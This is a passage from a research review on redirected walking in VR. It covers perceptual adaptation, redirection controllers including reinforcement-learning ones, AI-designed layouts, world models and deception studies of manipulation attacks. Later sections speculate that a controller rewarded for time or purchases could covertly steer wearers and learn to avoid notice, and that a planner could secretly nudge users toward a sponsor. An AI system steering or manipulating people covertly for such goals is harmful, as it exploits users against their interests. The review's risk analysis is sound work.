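Training moved the range between the two thresholds to the right but barely widened it, from 12.6 to 13.2 degrees per metre. The psychometric curve was also just as steep, so people did not become less sensitive overall. Because of the shift, they became twice as good at detecting curves to the left. A program that steers both left and right, as most do to keep people near the middle of a room, would therefore gain little from this training.

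Adaptation would also make it harder for the program to stop steering unnoticed. After the second training, participants could detect a leftward curve of only 1.6 degrees per metre, so an ordinary straight walk was close to feeling curved. If adaptation went much further, a wearer might notice when the program returned to a one-to-one mapping.

People may have judged each curve against those they had just walked. After 150 rightward curves, they might call a mild one "left" even if it felt the same as before. A true forced choice, like Rothacher's, would help to rule this out. The thresholds also come from functions fitted to everyone's pooled answers, and the paper's statistical tests cover only the midpoint and steepness, so the evidence that the midpoint moved is stronger than the evidence for the exact 40 percent.

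Bölling and colleagues suggest leading people along a spiral that tightens as they adapt, but they trained everyone at one fixed gain. How far a spiral could go depends on whether perception keeps adapting as the curve tightens. In their experiment, the curve that felt straight shifted by about 70 percent of the training curve (4.2 of 6 degrees per metre). If it always shifted by 70 percent, a program could tighten the curve until the remaining 30 percent equalled about 6 degrees per metre, roughly the distance between what felt straight and the rightward threshold. The curve would then be 20 degrees per metre, a circle with a radius of just under 3 metres. If adaptation has a ceiling, as implicit adaptation in reaching does, the limit might stay near the 10.6 degrees per metre that Bölling and colleagues measured. The second round of training at the same gain added nothing to the first,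 but only an experiment with a rising gain could show which is right.

### What carries over to the next session

A 2026 follow-up from the same university, *Long-term Adaptation in VR* by Hypki, Anvari and colleagues, tested whether adaptation builds up over days. Ten people each completed nine sessions in two weeks, walking the same rightward curve 200 times per session. At the start of each session, they looked at a straight virtual path, which then disappeared, and tried to walk 5.75 metres along it without seeing anything.

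From the second session on, most of these first walks ended about a metre to the right of where they had ended before the experiment. A walker who followed the full training curve would have ended 1.7 metres to the right. The drift was still there after a weekend without virtual reality. Using the first attempt before the experiment as the baseline somewhat exaggerates the effect, because several people had veered left on it. Compared with a second attempt before training, the drift was between 0.5 and 0.9 metres.

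Hypki and colleagues think that putting on the headset cues the learned way of walking, much as people readjust quickly to a familiar pair of glasses. They could not establish whether participants knew they had drifted. When participants turned round and pointed to where they had started, their accuracy had not changed measurably, but their answers varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Detection thresholds did not change significantly over the two weeks. The experimenters measured them at the start, the day after the fourth session, and the day after the ninth. Bölling's participants had also largely returned to their original sense of straight by the next day, although the pooled threshold for rightward curves stayed high. So there is good evidence that a movement habit can last for days in a headset, but little evidence that a program could build on the previous day's adaptation to bend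 the path further without being noticed.

The threshold tests seem to have undone some of the learning. They included curves of many strengths in both directions, and people drifted only about 40 centimetres when they then tried to walk straight. Hypki and colleagues expect ordinary redirection to cause little adaptation because its gains also keep changing. They call this reassuring for safety but have not tested it. A program would remove this protection if it always bent the path the same way, which it could do in any task where people walk back and forth between two places.

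### What people feel while their gait adapts

Treadmill experiments show in more detail how perception changes during adaptation. A split-belt treadmill has a separate belt under each foot. When one belt runs faster, people at first take uneven steps, then gradually even them out. The mismatch is physical and people see their surroundings normally, so the results apply to redirected walking only by analogy.

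People vary greatly in how well they notice that one treadmill belt is moving faster than the other. Müller and Kopiske (2025), in *Perceiving inter-leg speed differences while walking on a split-belt treadmill*, tested 48 people walking at 1 metre per second. The average threshold was a speed difference of just over 7 percent, but individual thresholds ranged from about 2 to 16 percent.

In *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control, while perceptual prediction errors drive motor memory*, Gonzalez-Rubio, Costello and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 14 people which leg felt slower while one treadmill belt ran half a metre per second faster than the other. The belts initially felt equally fast when their speeds matched, but by the end they felt equally fast when their speeds differed by 0.29 metres per second. This shift was 58 percent of the actual difference, ranging from 47 to 74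 percent across participants. As in Bölling's experiment, people could still distinguish small differences as well as before. When the belts returned to the same speed, their speeds felt unequal.

Perception adapts less completely than movement. In Rossi, Leech and colleagues (2025), *Automatic learning mechanisms for flexible human locomotion*, people learned to take even steps on a treadmill with one belt running a metre per second faster than the other. When the experimenters then slowed the fast belt over about 80 seconds, the belts felt equal while the difference was between 0.64 and 0.39 metres per second. A person can therefore adapt their steps completely and still feel much of the disturbance that caused the adaptation. In a headset, smooth and accurate walking would be weak evidence that the wearer had stopped noticing the steering.

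Rossi and colleagues also found that people lost part of the learned gait at once when they no longer needed it. Their steps stayed even until the speed difference between the belts had fallen by half, then became uneven. The researchers attribute this to two processes, one that switches quickly between walking patterns and another that changes slowly and causes the aftereffect. Both appear to work without deliberate control.

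Gonzalez-Rubio's results suggest that the more normal an alteration comes to feel, the less it affects people's movement after it ends. The participants whose sense of normal had shifted furthest had the smallest aftereffects in the activity of their leg muscles. But there were only 14 participants, and the relationship disappeared when the experimenters measured step length instead, so how the shift in what feels normal relates to the aftereffects remains open.

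### Whether small errors cause any adaptation

If people adapted only to large errors, a program that made only small alterations would neither raise the wearer's threshold nor leave an aftereffect. In *Evidence of sensory error threshold in triggering locomotor adaptations in humans*, Herrick and Yakovenko (2025) argue that walking works this way. They reason that the nervous system should tolerate small errors because constantly adjusting to harmless irregularities could make people fall.

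Twenty-three people walked on an ordinary treadmill. Eleven walked for 10 minutes with a bar strapped below one knee, which restricted the swing of the other leg. The other 12 wore a similar bar and also had to limp, putting more weight on one leg. When the bar came off, the first group walked evenly straight away. The second group's steps were uneven at first and became more regular over the next 20 minutes, although only seven of the 12 clearly showed this pattern.

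This shows that some disturbances of walking leave no measurable aftereffect, but it doesn't show that the size of the error was the reason. The limping group faced a different kind of disturbance, which they were instructed to produce. By the paper's measure of uneven timing, the bar alone disturbed walking more (0.171) than the bar and limp did in the seven people who adapted (0.103). Uneven loading of the legs may matter more than the size of the error, as Herrick and Yakovenko suggest.

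In 2026, Kim and colleagues found that people adapt to reaching errors of a single degree, so any minimum error needed for adaptation in reaching must be very small. For curved walking in a headset, any such minimum is at most 6 degrees per metre, because people in Bölling's experiment adapted to that curvature, which was below their average detection threshold. Testing whether people stop adapting below some level would require training them with much gentler curves.

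### After the headset comes off

Both Münster experiments measured drift in people's walking while they still wore the headset, in a virtual scene with few or no landmarks. Neither tested people after they had taken it off, but Bölling and colleagues warn that similar errors could occur in the real world immediately afterwards.

The nearest evidence comes from *Stepping in Place While Voluntarily Turning Around Produces a Long-Lasting Posteffect* (Sozzi and Schieppati, 2016), in which 16 people stepped in place for 12 minutes on a platform that turned at 60 degrees per second, while they kept facing the same way. When the platform stopped, they closed their eyes and tried to keep stepping in place. All of them turned, at an average peak of 19 degrees per second, and none reported feeling it. The turning took nearly 8 minutes on average to fade, with large differences between people. In earlier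 studies of the same effect, people who tried to walk straight across a firm floor without sight walked in a curve.

Redirected walking is a much weaker stimulus than the platform. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, Bölling's training curve turned people at 6 degrees per second, a tenth of the platform's speed. If the aftereffect shrank in proportion, someone walking in the dark would turn at about 2 degrees per second and be about 40 centimetres off course after 5 metres. This is an extrapolation from a different task, but an error of that size would be enough to miss a doorway at night and easy to correct with the lights on.

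People relearn normal movement faster when they can see their errors. In the illustrative model, someone who has adapted by 25 degrees and can see the result of each movement loses 12 percent of the remaining adaptation per movement, and is within 1 degree of normal after about 26 movements. Without sight, they lose only the 2 percent due to forgetting, and need about 160. The stepped training by Modchalingam and colleagues left an even more persistent aftereffect, which hardly declined over nine reaches made without sight. At 22 degrees, it would put the hand about 15 centimetres to one side at the end of a 40-centimetre reach, so someone reaching in the dark could plausibly knock over a cup.

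It is unclear how far such errors spread to other movements. Werner and colleagues tested the untrained hand and found the most transfer in people who were most aware of the rotation. After gradual training with a 30-degree rotation, when awareness was low, the untrained hand still showed about 30 percent transfer. The group that adapted gradually to a 75-degree rotation had a larger aftereffect in the trained hand than the group that met it suddenly. Unnoticed adaptation may therefore spread less to other movements but be harder to undo in the trained one.

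For walking, Bölling and colleagues cite two conflicting results. People who adapted to a shifted walking direction in a headset did not throw or kick differently afterwards, whereas people who walked with prism glasses changed their sense of straight ahead. The headset might explain the difference if it acts as a cue that keeps the learned behaviour separate from ordinary life. If so, the wearer would be fairly safe walking around without the headset, but would start drifting again on putting it back on.

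None of these experiments measured falls or collisions, but they suggest that the risk is greatest in the first minutes after a long session of one-sided steering, particularly in poor light. Varied movement seems to reduce this risk quickly, as the mixed curves in the threshold tests did for Hypki's participants. Hypki and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had adapted to a displaced virtual hand returned to normal after briefly using an unaltered one.

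## Software that decides when and where to steer

In most experiments on altered walking, researchers chose the gains beforehand. Bölling's participants, for example, walked the same rightward curve 150 times. A working system can't rely on a fixed plan, because wearers go where they like. It needs a redirection controller, a program that chooses from moment to moment which gains to apply and in which direction. Detection thresholds limit how strongly the program can steer someone unnoticed, but where the person ends up depends on the rule or training its designers gave it.

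### Steer-to-centre, and what happens at the wall

The simplest general rule is steer-to-centre, which Razzaque proposed. The controller takes the wearer's position and heading from the tracking system, calculates the direction to the middle of the room, and applies curvature gain to steer them toward it. If the middle lies to the wearer's left, the scene turns so that their path bends left. The middle is a sensible target because it is usually the point furthest from any wall.

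Razzaque also proposed keeping people on a circle around the middle (steer-to-orbit) and guiding them to one of several fixed points on the floor (steer-to-multiple-targets). According to *ARC*, steer-to-centre has regularly outperformed other rules in various settings, while steer-to-orbit does well when people walk long, straight virtual paths.

A controller can adjust distance as well as direction. *Redirection Controller Using Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2019) sets the translation gain to 1.06 − 0.2 cos α, where α is the angle between the walking direction and the direction to the middle of the room. Someone walking straight away from the middle gets a gain of 1.26, so they approach the wall more slowly than they seem to. Someone walking straight toward the middle gets a gain of 0.86, so they cover more real distance than they see. Both values are Steinicke's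 thresholds.

If the wearer still comes too close to a wall, the controller orders a reset. The display shows the wearer a full turn on the spot, but the controller sets how far they really turn and therefore which way they walk next. Chang and colleagues compared turning people toward the middle of the room with turning them toward the longest open stretch of floor. In a simulated room with three obstacles, turning them toward the longest stretch led to 20 to 27 percent fewer resets. The wearer notices the reset but cannot see which real direction they are facing afterwards, so the controller can still redirect them without their knowledge.

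All of these rules are reactive, meaning they use only the wearer's present and past movements. A predictive controller forecasts the wearer's path and can do better if the forecast is right. A scripted controller, such as the program that moved the doors in Suma's virtual office, follows a plan for one route and can fail badly if the wearer leaves that route.

### Matching the real room to the virtual scene

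Steer-to-centre ignores what the wearer sees. A wearer is unlikely to turn left if there is a virtual wall on that side, and a controller can use that. The *ARC* controller adds up the distances to the nearest obstacles in several directions, in both the real room and the virtual scene, and steers so that the wearer is about as close to obstacles in one as in the other. A path that avoids virtual obstacles is then more likely to avoid real ones too.

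A follow-up paper, *Redirected Walking in Static and Dynamic Scenes Using Visibility Polygons* (Williams, Bera and Manocha, 2021), compares shapes instead of sums. A point's visibility polygon is all the floor that someone standing there could see, and so could reach in a straight line. At every frame, the controller computes this polygon for the wearer's real and virtual positions. It takes the slice of the virtual polygon that the wearer is heading into, finds the slice of the real polygon with the most similar area, and applies gains to steer the wearer there. In simulations with one walker and either fixed or moving obstacles, the controller needed significantly fewer resets than earlier ones.

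*ARC* also reduced collisions while applying weaker gains than competing controllers. A controller with more information can therefore steer people more effectively without turning the scene any faster. A detection threshold limits how strongly the program can steer at each step, but not how well it aims the steering.

### A controller trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that produce the highest total reward. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning because they had too little data on good steering decisions for a program to copy.

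Their controller receives 64 numbers at each step. Two give the wearer's position in the real room, and one gives the direction they face relative to the middle of the room. Sixty give the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle in every direction around the wearer, at 6-degree intervals, and the last is the controller's previous output. A neural network can use these numbers to set a curvature gain, a translation gain and the angle of the next reset.

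The network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and fixed formulas convert them into gains. The translation gain is 1.06 plus 0.2 times the output, so it always stays between 0.86 and 1.26. The curvature gain is 0.1333 times the output, so it cannot bend the path more sharply than the conventional radius of 7.5 metres.

The reward consists entirely of penalties. The table gives their sizes, calculated from Chang's formulas, for an empty room of 15 by 15 metres. One step is a tenth of a metre of walking.

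| What happens | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curvature or translation gain at its strongest | 0.01 per step for each |
| Change from the strongest left curve to the strongest right curve | 0.2 |
| Walking in the middle of the room | About 0.06 per step |
| Walking right beside a wall | About 0.2 per step |
| Reset | 45 |

(As printed, the formula for curvature subtracts 1 from the gain before squaring it. That looks like a slip, since a straight path has a curvature gain of 0, so the table follows the paper's description in words.)

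The network trained on simulated walkers that headed straight for a series of random targets 2 to 12 metres apart. Sixteen walkers ran in parallel for a total of 16 million steps, or 1,600 kilometres, which took about two hours on a PC. The trained network needs about 0.3 milliseconds per frame, so almost any headset application could run it.

Chang and colleagues then replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones, one at a time. Over 100 simulated kilometres in an empty room, the hand-written rules alone led to 3,994 resets, or one every 25 metres. Replacing only the curvature rule led to 3,996. Replacing the rules for translation gains or reset angles gave slightly worse results, so they kept those rules and used the network only for curvature.

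The network's advantage appeared when the room contained obstacles. With three cubes 2.5 metres wide in random places, the hand-written rules led to a reset about every 12 metres, while a network retrained in such rooms led to one about every 15 metres, or 20 percent fewer resets. A network trained only in the empty room also beat the rules, but by a smaller margin. The learned controller did worse than the rules when targets were close together or when people walked as they would in an office building. Most people using a headset at home probably take short walks with frequent turns.

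### What happened with real people

Simulated walkers follow their path exactly and don't get sick. The learned gains rose and fell continually, and Chang and colleagues worried that real people might notice this or feel ill. In a later paper with the same title, Chang, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) tested the controller on real users. It led to fewer resets than the conventional rules and about as much sickness. *Evaluate Optimal Redirected Walking Planning Using Reinforcement Learning* describes another live test of Chang's design, in which users reached the boundary significantly less often than under steer-to-centre and found the experience about equally immersive.

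Strauss, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *A Steering Algorithm for Redirected Walking Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network to set all three gains from the user's position and orientation alone. It outperformed steer-to-centre on simulated paths but made no significant difference to the distance travelled on real ones. So reinforcement learning can produce a controller that works on people, but it improves only modestly on simple rules.

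Similar rates of sickness also don't show that people failed to notice the changing gains. Most threshold experiments hold the gain constant while the participant walks or turns. Zou's distractor experiment is an exception, and some of its participants reported noticing changes in speed. A controller can therefore stay within a published threshold at every moment and still be noticeable because of how often it changes the gain.

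### Why the cap does most of the restraining

In Chang's design, the penalty for one reset equals the penalty for 4,500 steps, or 450 metres, at the strongest curvature. A walker typically covers 25 metres between resets, and the penalty for steering at the strongest curvature over that distance is only 2.5 points, compared with 45 for the reset. The reward therefore does little to discourage strong steering, which stays within the conventional limit because the design caps the action.

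If Chang and colleagues had kept the reward but removed the cap on curvature, training would probably have produced steering that many people could feel. Doubling the maximum curvature would quadruple its penalty to 10 points per 25 metres, but the stronger curve would make up for the extra 7.5 points if it prevented just one reset in six.

Other designs also use detection thresholds to limit how strongly the software can steer, while the objective is to avoid collisions. Williams and colleagues define the task as finding a real path that avoids obstacles while keeping gains within the user's measured thresholds. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2024) impose the same requirement on a controller that steers toward a chosen target. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland include detection thresholds and a mechanism for smoothing the gains among the parts of a redirection system.

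The objective is easy to separate from the rest of the program. In *Real-time Optimal Planning for Redirected Walking Using Deep Q-Learning* (Lee, Cho and Lee, 2019), the software steers the wearer toward whichever target a learned model estimates will best avoid future collisions, instead of toward the middle of the room. The same steering would work equally well if someone had chosen the target for another reason.

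### If designers rewarded something else

The controllers described here steer walkers without their noticing, but none has steered them toward a goal of its own. The designers set the objective, and most wearers would presumably share it. These studies did not test other rewards, so their effects can only be inferred from how the controllers work.

Steering people to a chosen spot in the real room would need the least change. Some researchers already do this so that people can touch a real object where they see a virtual one, which is called passive haptics. Coles and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that applied reinforcement learning to redirected walking for this purpose. With the usual cap on curvature, a controller could place someone who walks 5 metres "straight ahead" anywhere in a band about 3 metres wide. If it could also order a reset, it could send them in any direction. A cap on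 gains would not prevent this, because the controller would use the same gains for a different purpose.

Steering a wearer to a chosen spot in the virtual world is harder, because redirection normally leaves the virtual route to the wearer. But a controller could make some routes more tiring than others. If a virtual shop and a virtual exit were both 10 metres away, a translation gain of 1.26 toward the shop and 0.86 toward the exit would make the wearer walk 7.9 real metres to the shop and 11.6 to the exit. Each gain is at the edge of the range that Steinicke's participants could not reliably detect, though someone who walked both routes might notice the difference between them. Whether the extra effort would change anyone's choice is unknown.

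Resets could have a similar effect. A controller can partly choose when the wearer reaches a wall, so it could interrupt them more often on the way to the exit. The wearer would notice each interruption but would have a plausible explanation for it, which is that the room is small.

If the controller were rewarded for time spent in the headset, it might behave almost as it does now. Collisions, sickness and frequent resets drive people away, so avoiding them would still increase the reward. The controller's behaviour would differ mainly when a longer session was against the wearer's interests, for example when someone tired headed for the exit. The average number of resets per session could easily fail to show this difference.

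Purchases would be harder to train on because no simulator reproduces what people buy as simply as Chang's reproduces how they walk, so the developer would have to use data from real customers. Chang's 1,600 kilometres of training equal about 444 hours of walking at 1 metre per second. A thousand wearers would exceed that in half an hour each. Purchases are much rarer than resets, so training on them would need far more data, but a company with millions of users could collect it.

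A program trained on real people could also learn to avoid being noticed. Chang's simulated walkers never became suspicious or took off the headset, so the network could not learn from them to avoid suspicion. Real wearers who notice steering may leave, which would lower a reward based on time spent or purchases. Training would then favour steering that people don't notice or don't mind, even if no designer had asked for concealment.

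### What eye tracking and calibration would add

Chang's 64 inputs describe the room and the wearer's place in it, but not where the wearer is looking, what is in the virtual scene, or how sensitive that person is to redirection.

With eye tracking, a controller could save its larger turns for blinks and rapid eye movements, although it would need a more reliable blink detector than Langbehn's. It could also use a model like Li's, which predicts from gaze how likely someone is to notice an altered arm, and steer more strongly when the predicted likelihood is low. Eye tracking also shows what interests a person, which is of little use for avoiding walls but would be valuable to a controller rewarded for purchases.

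Calibration would replace the common cap with one for each wearer. Matsumoto, who had worked on Chang's controller, studied these individual differences in a doctoral thesis, *A Study of Redirected Walking With Individual Characteristics of the Sensory Systems* (2021). The best evidence that calibration is difficult is Hutton's experiment, where calibrating with five minutes of testing hid rotation no better than using the population average.

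A controller in regular use could estimate a wearer's detection threshold without a separate test, by raising the gain slightly on some walks and recording whether the wearer slowed down, looked around or ended the session early. These signs are much noisier than answers to a direct question, since people slow down for many reasons, but there would be thousands of them over several weeks. The controller would sometimes have to exceed the threshold to locate it, so some people would probably notice, at least during the first weeks.

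### Layouts that do part of the steering

An AI system can also design the scene so that the wearer needs less redirection. *HCVR Scene Generation*, from January 2026, does this with a large language model, starting from a plan of the wearer's real room, a virtual floor plan and a written description of the scene.

The program first compares visibility polygons at points throughout both spaces. At each virtual point, it considers 36 directions, and for each direction it tries 10 real turns that are possible at rotation gains between 0.67 and 1.24. This produces a map of where a person could walk freely under redirection and where they would soon meet a real obstacle. The language model then selects furniture and specifies how the pieces should be placed relative to one another. Another part of the program checks that everything fits inside the rooms. Finally, the program moves and resizes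 the furniture to cover as much as possible of the floor where a person would soon meet an obstacle. Wearers walk around a sofa or a table as they would at home, so they keep to the areas where redirection works.

Sixteen people tried the scenes. Under the same redirection algorithm, they had about 23 times fewer physical collisions in these scenes than in scenes that a language model had laid out without the map. They rated the overall layout of the map-based scenes slightly higher, but the position and rotation of the objects slightly lower. In some tests, the layout affected collisions more than the choice of redirection algorithm did.

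The steering is deliberate and serves the wearer's safety. Wearers can see the furniture but not that it is also there to steer them, as with the computer screens in Suma's virtual office. The language model finishes before the person starts walking, so it does not respond to what they do. A developer could use the same method to steer people toward a product, by giving the program a map of the places where customers buy and having it block the other routes with furniture, though this is an inference.

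### Generated video in a headset

In all of these systems, an ordinary graphics program still draws the picture, so the virtual camera has an exact position. A world model, by contrast, is a generative AI model that produces the next view from earlier views and the user's actions, and it doesn't need a stored three-dimensional scene.

In *Generated Reality*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a commercial headset that tracks the position and rotation of the wearer's head, the pose of each wrist and the angles of 20 joints in each hand. A video model uses these measurements and the last few images it generated to produce the next ones. To make this fast enough for interaction, Xie and colleagues trained a version of the model with fewer processing steps to imitate a slower version that generates whole clips at once.

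The system runs at 11 images per second with a delay of 1.4 seconds, streaming from a powerful remote graphics processor. In a user study, people did better on three tasks and felt much more in control than with the systems Xie and colleagues used for comparison. People can therefore feel they control a display even when it responds far more slowly than a normal headset.

*Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 system in which one model generates a character that follows the user's instructions, at 720p and 25 to 42 frames per second. Another model edits live video, for example by replacing the background or the person's clothes. The system can convert these streams into separate views for the left and right eyes and send them to a headset.

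That makes the picture three-dimensional, but it does not necessarily change as the wearer walks. The character model generates its images from instructions and reference pictures, and its developers stabilised the backgrounds of its training videos to stop the scene from drifting. The editing model keeps the motion and timing of the original video. Redirected walking alters how the displayed view responds to the wearer's steps, and neither design links the two. A generated character could still ask someone to come closer, but the person would hear the request.

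### World models on flat screens

The best-known world models run on ordinary screens, where the user presses keys instead of walking. Google DeepMind previewed one of them, Genie 3, in August 2025. Road to VR's *Google’s ‘Genie 3’ Interactive Generative Video Model Takes Us One Step Closer* gives its output as 720p at 24 frames per second, whereas a Quest 3 headset shows each eye 2,064 by 2,208 pixels 90 times a second. To fill that display directly, a model would have to produce about 37 times as many pixels per second.

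Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, describe "steering powered by Gemini models", Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Here, steering means directing what happens in the simulation, not moving the user's body. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that only selected testers had access at first. Google opened it to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

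One AI system can plan a sequence of events while another turns each step into pictures. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, Gemini interprets the user's prompts and makes "dynamic plans within changing worlds". In a robotics experiment, a Gemini model wrote a plan with several steps and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation was running.

In these examples the plan serves the user's request. A developer could also give the planner an instruction that the user never sees, such as keeping people near a sponsor's building. The planner might then put a crowd in one street and a street musician in another. These events would influence where the user goes, so the displayed motion could still follow the user's movements exactly. Google DeepMind does not describe Genie 4 doing this, and there is no evidence that it does.

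### Why delay and drift get in the way

Redirected walking depends on the wearer seeing a small error, correcting it and quickly seeing the correction take effect. Ordinary headsets respond within a few hundredths of a second. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, someone walking at 1 metre per second has moved 1.4 metres before the picture shows the first step. They would be correcting an outdated error, and would probably overshoot and weave. If they turned their head by 30 degrees, the scene would briefly be wrong by 30 degrees, far more than in any subtle manipulation.

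The low frame rate makes the problem worse because the system has to rotate the view further with each image. To turn someone at 6 degrees per second, about Rothacher's threshold at a normal walking pace, a system showing 11 images per second has to rotate the view by 0.55 degrees with each image, compared with 0.07 degrees at 90 images per second. The headset's compositor could smooth out head turns by shifting the last image, as it does when an ordinary application is late with a new one. But shifting an image cannot properly show the view from a place the wearer has since walked to.

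Drift in the generated scene can also interfere with steering. Google DeepMind warns that details and objects in Genie 4 can change over time, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves through the scene. If the model shifts the scene by a few degrees, a controller set to add 6 degrees of turn per metre can't deliver that gain. People also give vision less weight when it is unreliable, so an unstable scene should steer them less effectively.

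Short sessions are less of an obstacle. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction. Road to VR's *Google’s Project Genie Makes Real-time Explorable Virtual Worlds* reported the same limit for the earlier Genie 3 prototype, which Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) introduced in *Project Genie*. A person walks about 60 metres in a minute, and 20 metres of steering at the usual cap is enough to nearly reverse their direction. But a minute is too short for the kind of adaptation that took Bölling's participants about 20 minutes of walking.

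Drift might even help a program that steers people by changing the layout. People used to objects changing in generated scenes would have little reason to be suspicious if a door reappeared in a different wall. Almost none of Suma's participants noticed such a change, even in an otherwise stable scene.

Ordinary graphics are still better than generated video for subtle steering because the camera is exact, the response is fast, and a learned controller adds less than a millisecond per frame. A language model can arrange the furniture before the wearer arrives. A developer could combine these parts today, without waiting for a world model fast enough to walk around in.

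## Experiments on people who were not told

Participants in threshold experiments, unlike ordinary users, are looking for the manipulation, so the thresholds may underestimate how much steering people would miss in everyday use. To test this, researchers run deception studies, in which they give participants a cover story and explain the real purpose afterwards.

A deception study gets much less information from each person than a study that warns its participants. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which tested a chatbot that could use people's heart rate and pupil size, put its undisclosed conversations first because people cannot become unaware again once they have been told. Rothacher's participants each judged 160 pairs of walks, but an unwarned person has only one first reaction. Estimating the share of people who notice a single gain to within 10 percentage points can take about 100 people,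 so testing six gains could take 600. The main deception studies with headsets had 20 to 64 participants. They can show that people miss a particular manipulation, but not how strong it would have to be before most people noticed.

### Players who drifted across a room

The best evidence about where people physically move comes from Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy (2019), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*. They recruited 64 people to play virtual reality games in a 3.4 by 3.4 metre room, and chose a spot on the floor 1.9 metres in front of each player. Everyone first played at least one ordinary round, which confirmed that the game alone did not lead them to the spot. They then slid the whole virtual scene toward the spot at 1 centimetre per second. They had switched off the grid that normally appears when a player nears a wall.

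Of the 64 players, 57 reached the spot, and 56 of those said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had not been aware of the manipulation. Thirteen bumped into the wall there and said they had not realized until then that they had moved far. Only two of the 64 noticed the scene moving. One went along with it, and the other, who was uncomfortable walking in a headset, stayed put as the scene moved away.

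| Game | Players | Reached the spot unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 27 | 26 |
| Xortex | 12 | 11 |
| Slingshot | 6 | 6 |
| Surgeon Simulator | 9 | 8 |
| Guns'n'Stories | 10 | 5 |

In the first four games, players followed the scene as it shifted because they needed to stand in a particular place to reach a virtual object, or gained an advantage by standing there. Players of Guns'n'Stories had no such reason, and five of the ten let the scene drift away. Those five did not notice a shift of nearly two metres, but they did not move to the intended spot either. A program can therefore shift the scene unnoticed and still fail to steer a wearer who has no reason to correct their position.

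Players corrected their position in two ways. In games with a lot of turning, they took many small steps and adjusted a little with each. Players who stood in place occasionally made a large movement forward to reach something, then did not come all the way back. Some said they had to reach further than normal, but felt they had returned to where they started.

Participants reached the spot after 182 seconds on average, about as long as the scene took, so they must have kept pace with it closely. People who had used virtual reality before took as long as those who had not.

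Two out of 64 is a low rate of noticing, although the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. It is less clear whether the rate was low because nobody had warned the players. Casey and colleagues tested only one speed, and they did not run the same drift on people who knew about it, who might have missed it too. The gain thresholds can't be used to answer this either, because the scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the player moved.

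The laboratory setting may also have helped keep the drift unnoticed. Players there can assume that someone will stop them before they get hurt, whereas at home a familiar sound or the edge of a rug might alert them to the drift.

### Walking past the edge of the safe area

*False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 people who did not know that the study concerned security. In the walking test, people walked quickly straight to a virtual target 2.25 metres away, near the edge of a marked safe area. With the display altered, they went an average of 60 centimetres past the edge over 15 walks, about 27 percent too far. The floor there was clear, but in a living room they could have hit a wall.

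Jiang and colleagues explain this by saying that immersed users fail to notice small shifts in the scene, but they do not report how many walkers noticed. Their figures on noticing come from separate tests with volunteers who knew virtual reality well. In one, the researchers gradually slowed the displayed movement. By the time it had fallen to 80 percent of real speed (a translation gain of 0.8), one of ten people had reported their position seemed wrong. In the other, the researchers gradually displaced the virtual hands, and two of ten people noticed an offset of less than 9 centimetres.

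These volunteers had been partly warned. The researchers had asked them to report anything unusual at once, and had given a wrong position or a misplaced hand as examples. A gain of 0.8 is below the lower threshold of 0.86 that Steinicke measured, but above the limit of 0.73 that Coles and colleagues list for a small empty virtual room, so it is hard to say whether the volunteers noticed less than participants in a forced-choice test would have. With one report from ten people, the true share of people who would notice could also be as high as 45 percent.

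### Reactions to false signals

A display can also affect how people react without moving them anywhere. In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied this in mixed reality, where a headset adds virtual objects to a view of the real room. A perceptual manipulation attack, a term they take from Tseng and colleagues, uses these objects to distort what people perceive and so influence their judgements or actions against their interest.

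The 21 participants believed the study was about how a headset affects performance. They sat in front of a real monitor and clicked a mouse as soon as a red box on the screen turned green. In one round, the headset sometimes added a floating virtual box, partly transparent and slightly offset so that people could still see the real one.

| Real box | Virtual box | Clicked too early | Clicked late |
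|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | 15 of 21 | 5 of the other 6 |
| Red | Red | 6 of 21 | 13 of the other 15 |
| Green | Green | – | 14 of 21 |
| Green | Red | – | 16 of 21 |

A click counted as "late" if it was more than two standard deviations slower than the group's average in an earlier round without virtual boxes. Nobody clicked too early in that round.

The false green box clearly misled people into clicking, but most of the delay seems to have come from distraction, because a virtual box that matched the real one slowed nearly as many people as one that contradicted it. People also became slower in general. On the trials in this round without a virtual box, 33 of 84 clicks were late, compared with 10 of 168 in the earlier round. Cheng and colleagues think the false signals had made participants more cautious. A manipulation may therefore still slow a person who has noticed it.

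In another task, participants counted virtual playing cards while an instruction to raise their hand appeared on the real monitor. The instruction grew larger and finally flashed, and the cards did not hide it, yet 13 of the 21 responded only after the cards had gone. Like the viewers who missed the gorilla, they were attending to something else.

These effects lasted seconds and occurred in a seated task with nothing at stake. The participants were mostly young people with a technical education, and some knew the researchers. The earlier round contained no virtual objects, so there is no direct comparison with a well-meant application that distracts people unintentionally.

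### Detours, purchases and personal details

None of the experiments so far gave people much choice about what to do. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave them more. The researchers told 26 people that the study was a test of helpful mixed reality applications. As participants followed arrows on the floor from one task to the next, the headset displayed a virtual warning sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes along the route. Twenty-three people walked around at least one of these obstacles. Only three of them thought the obstacles were real, and the other 20 knew they were virtual. Some explained that a virtual object might be hiding a real one, which is a sensible worry in a headset, and that a detour was little trouble.

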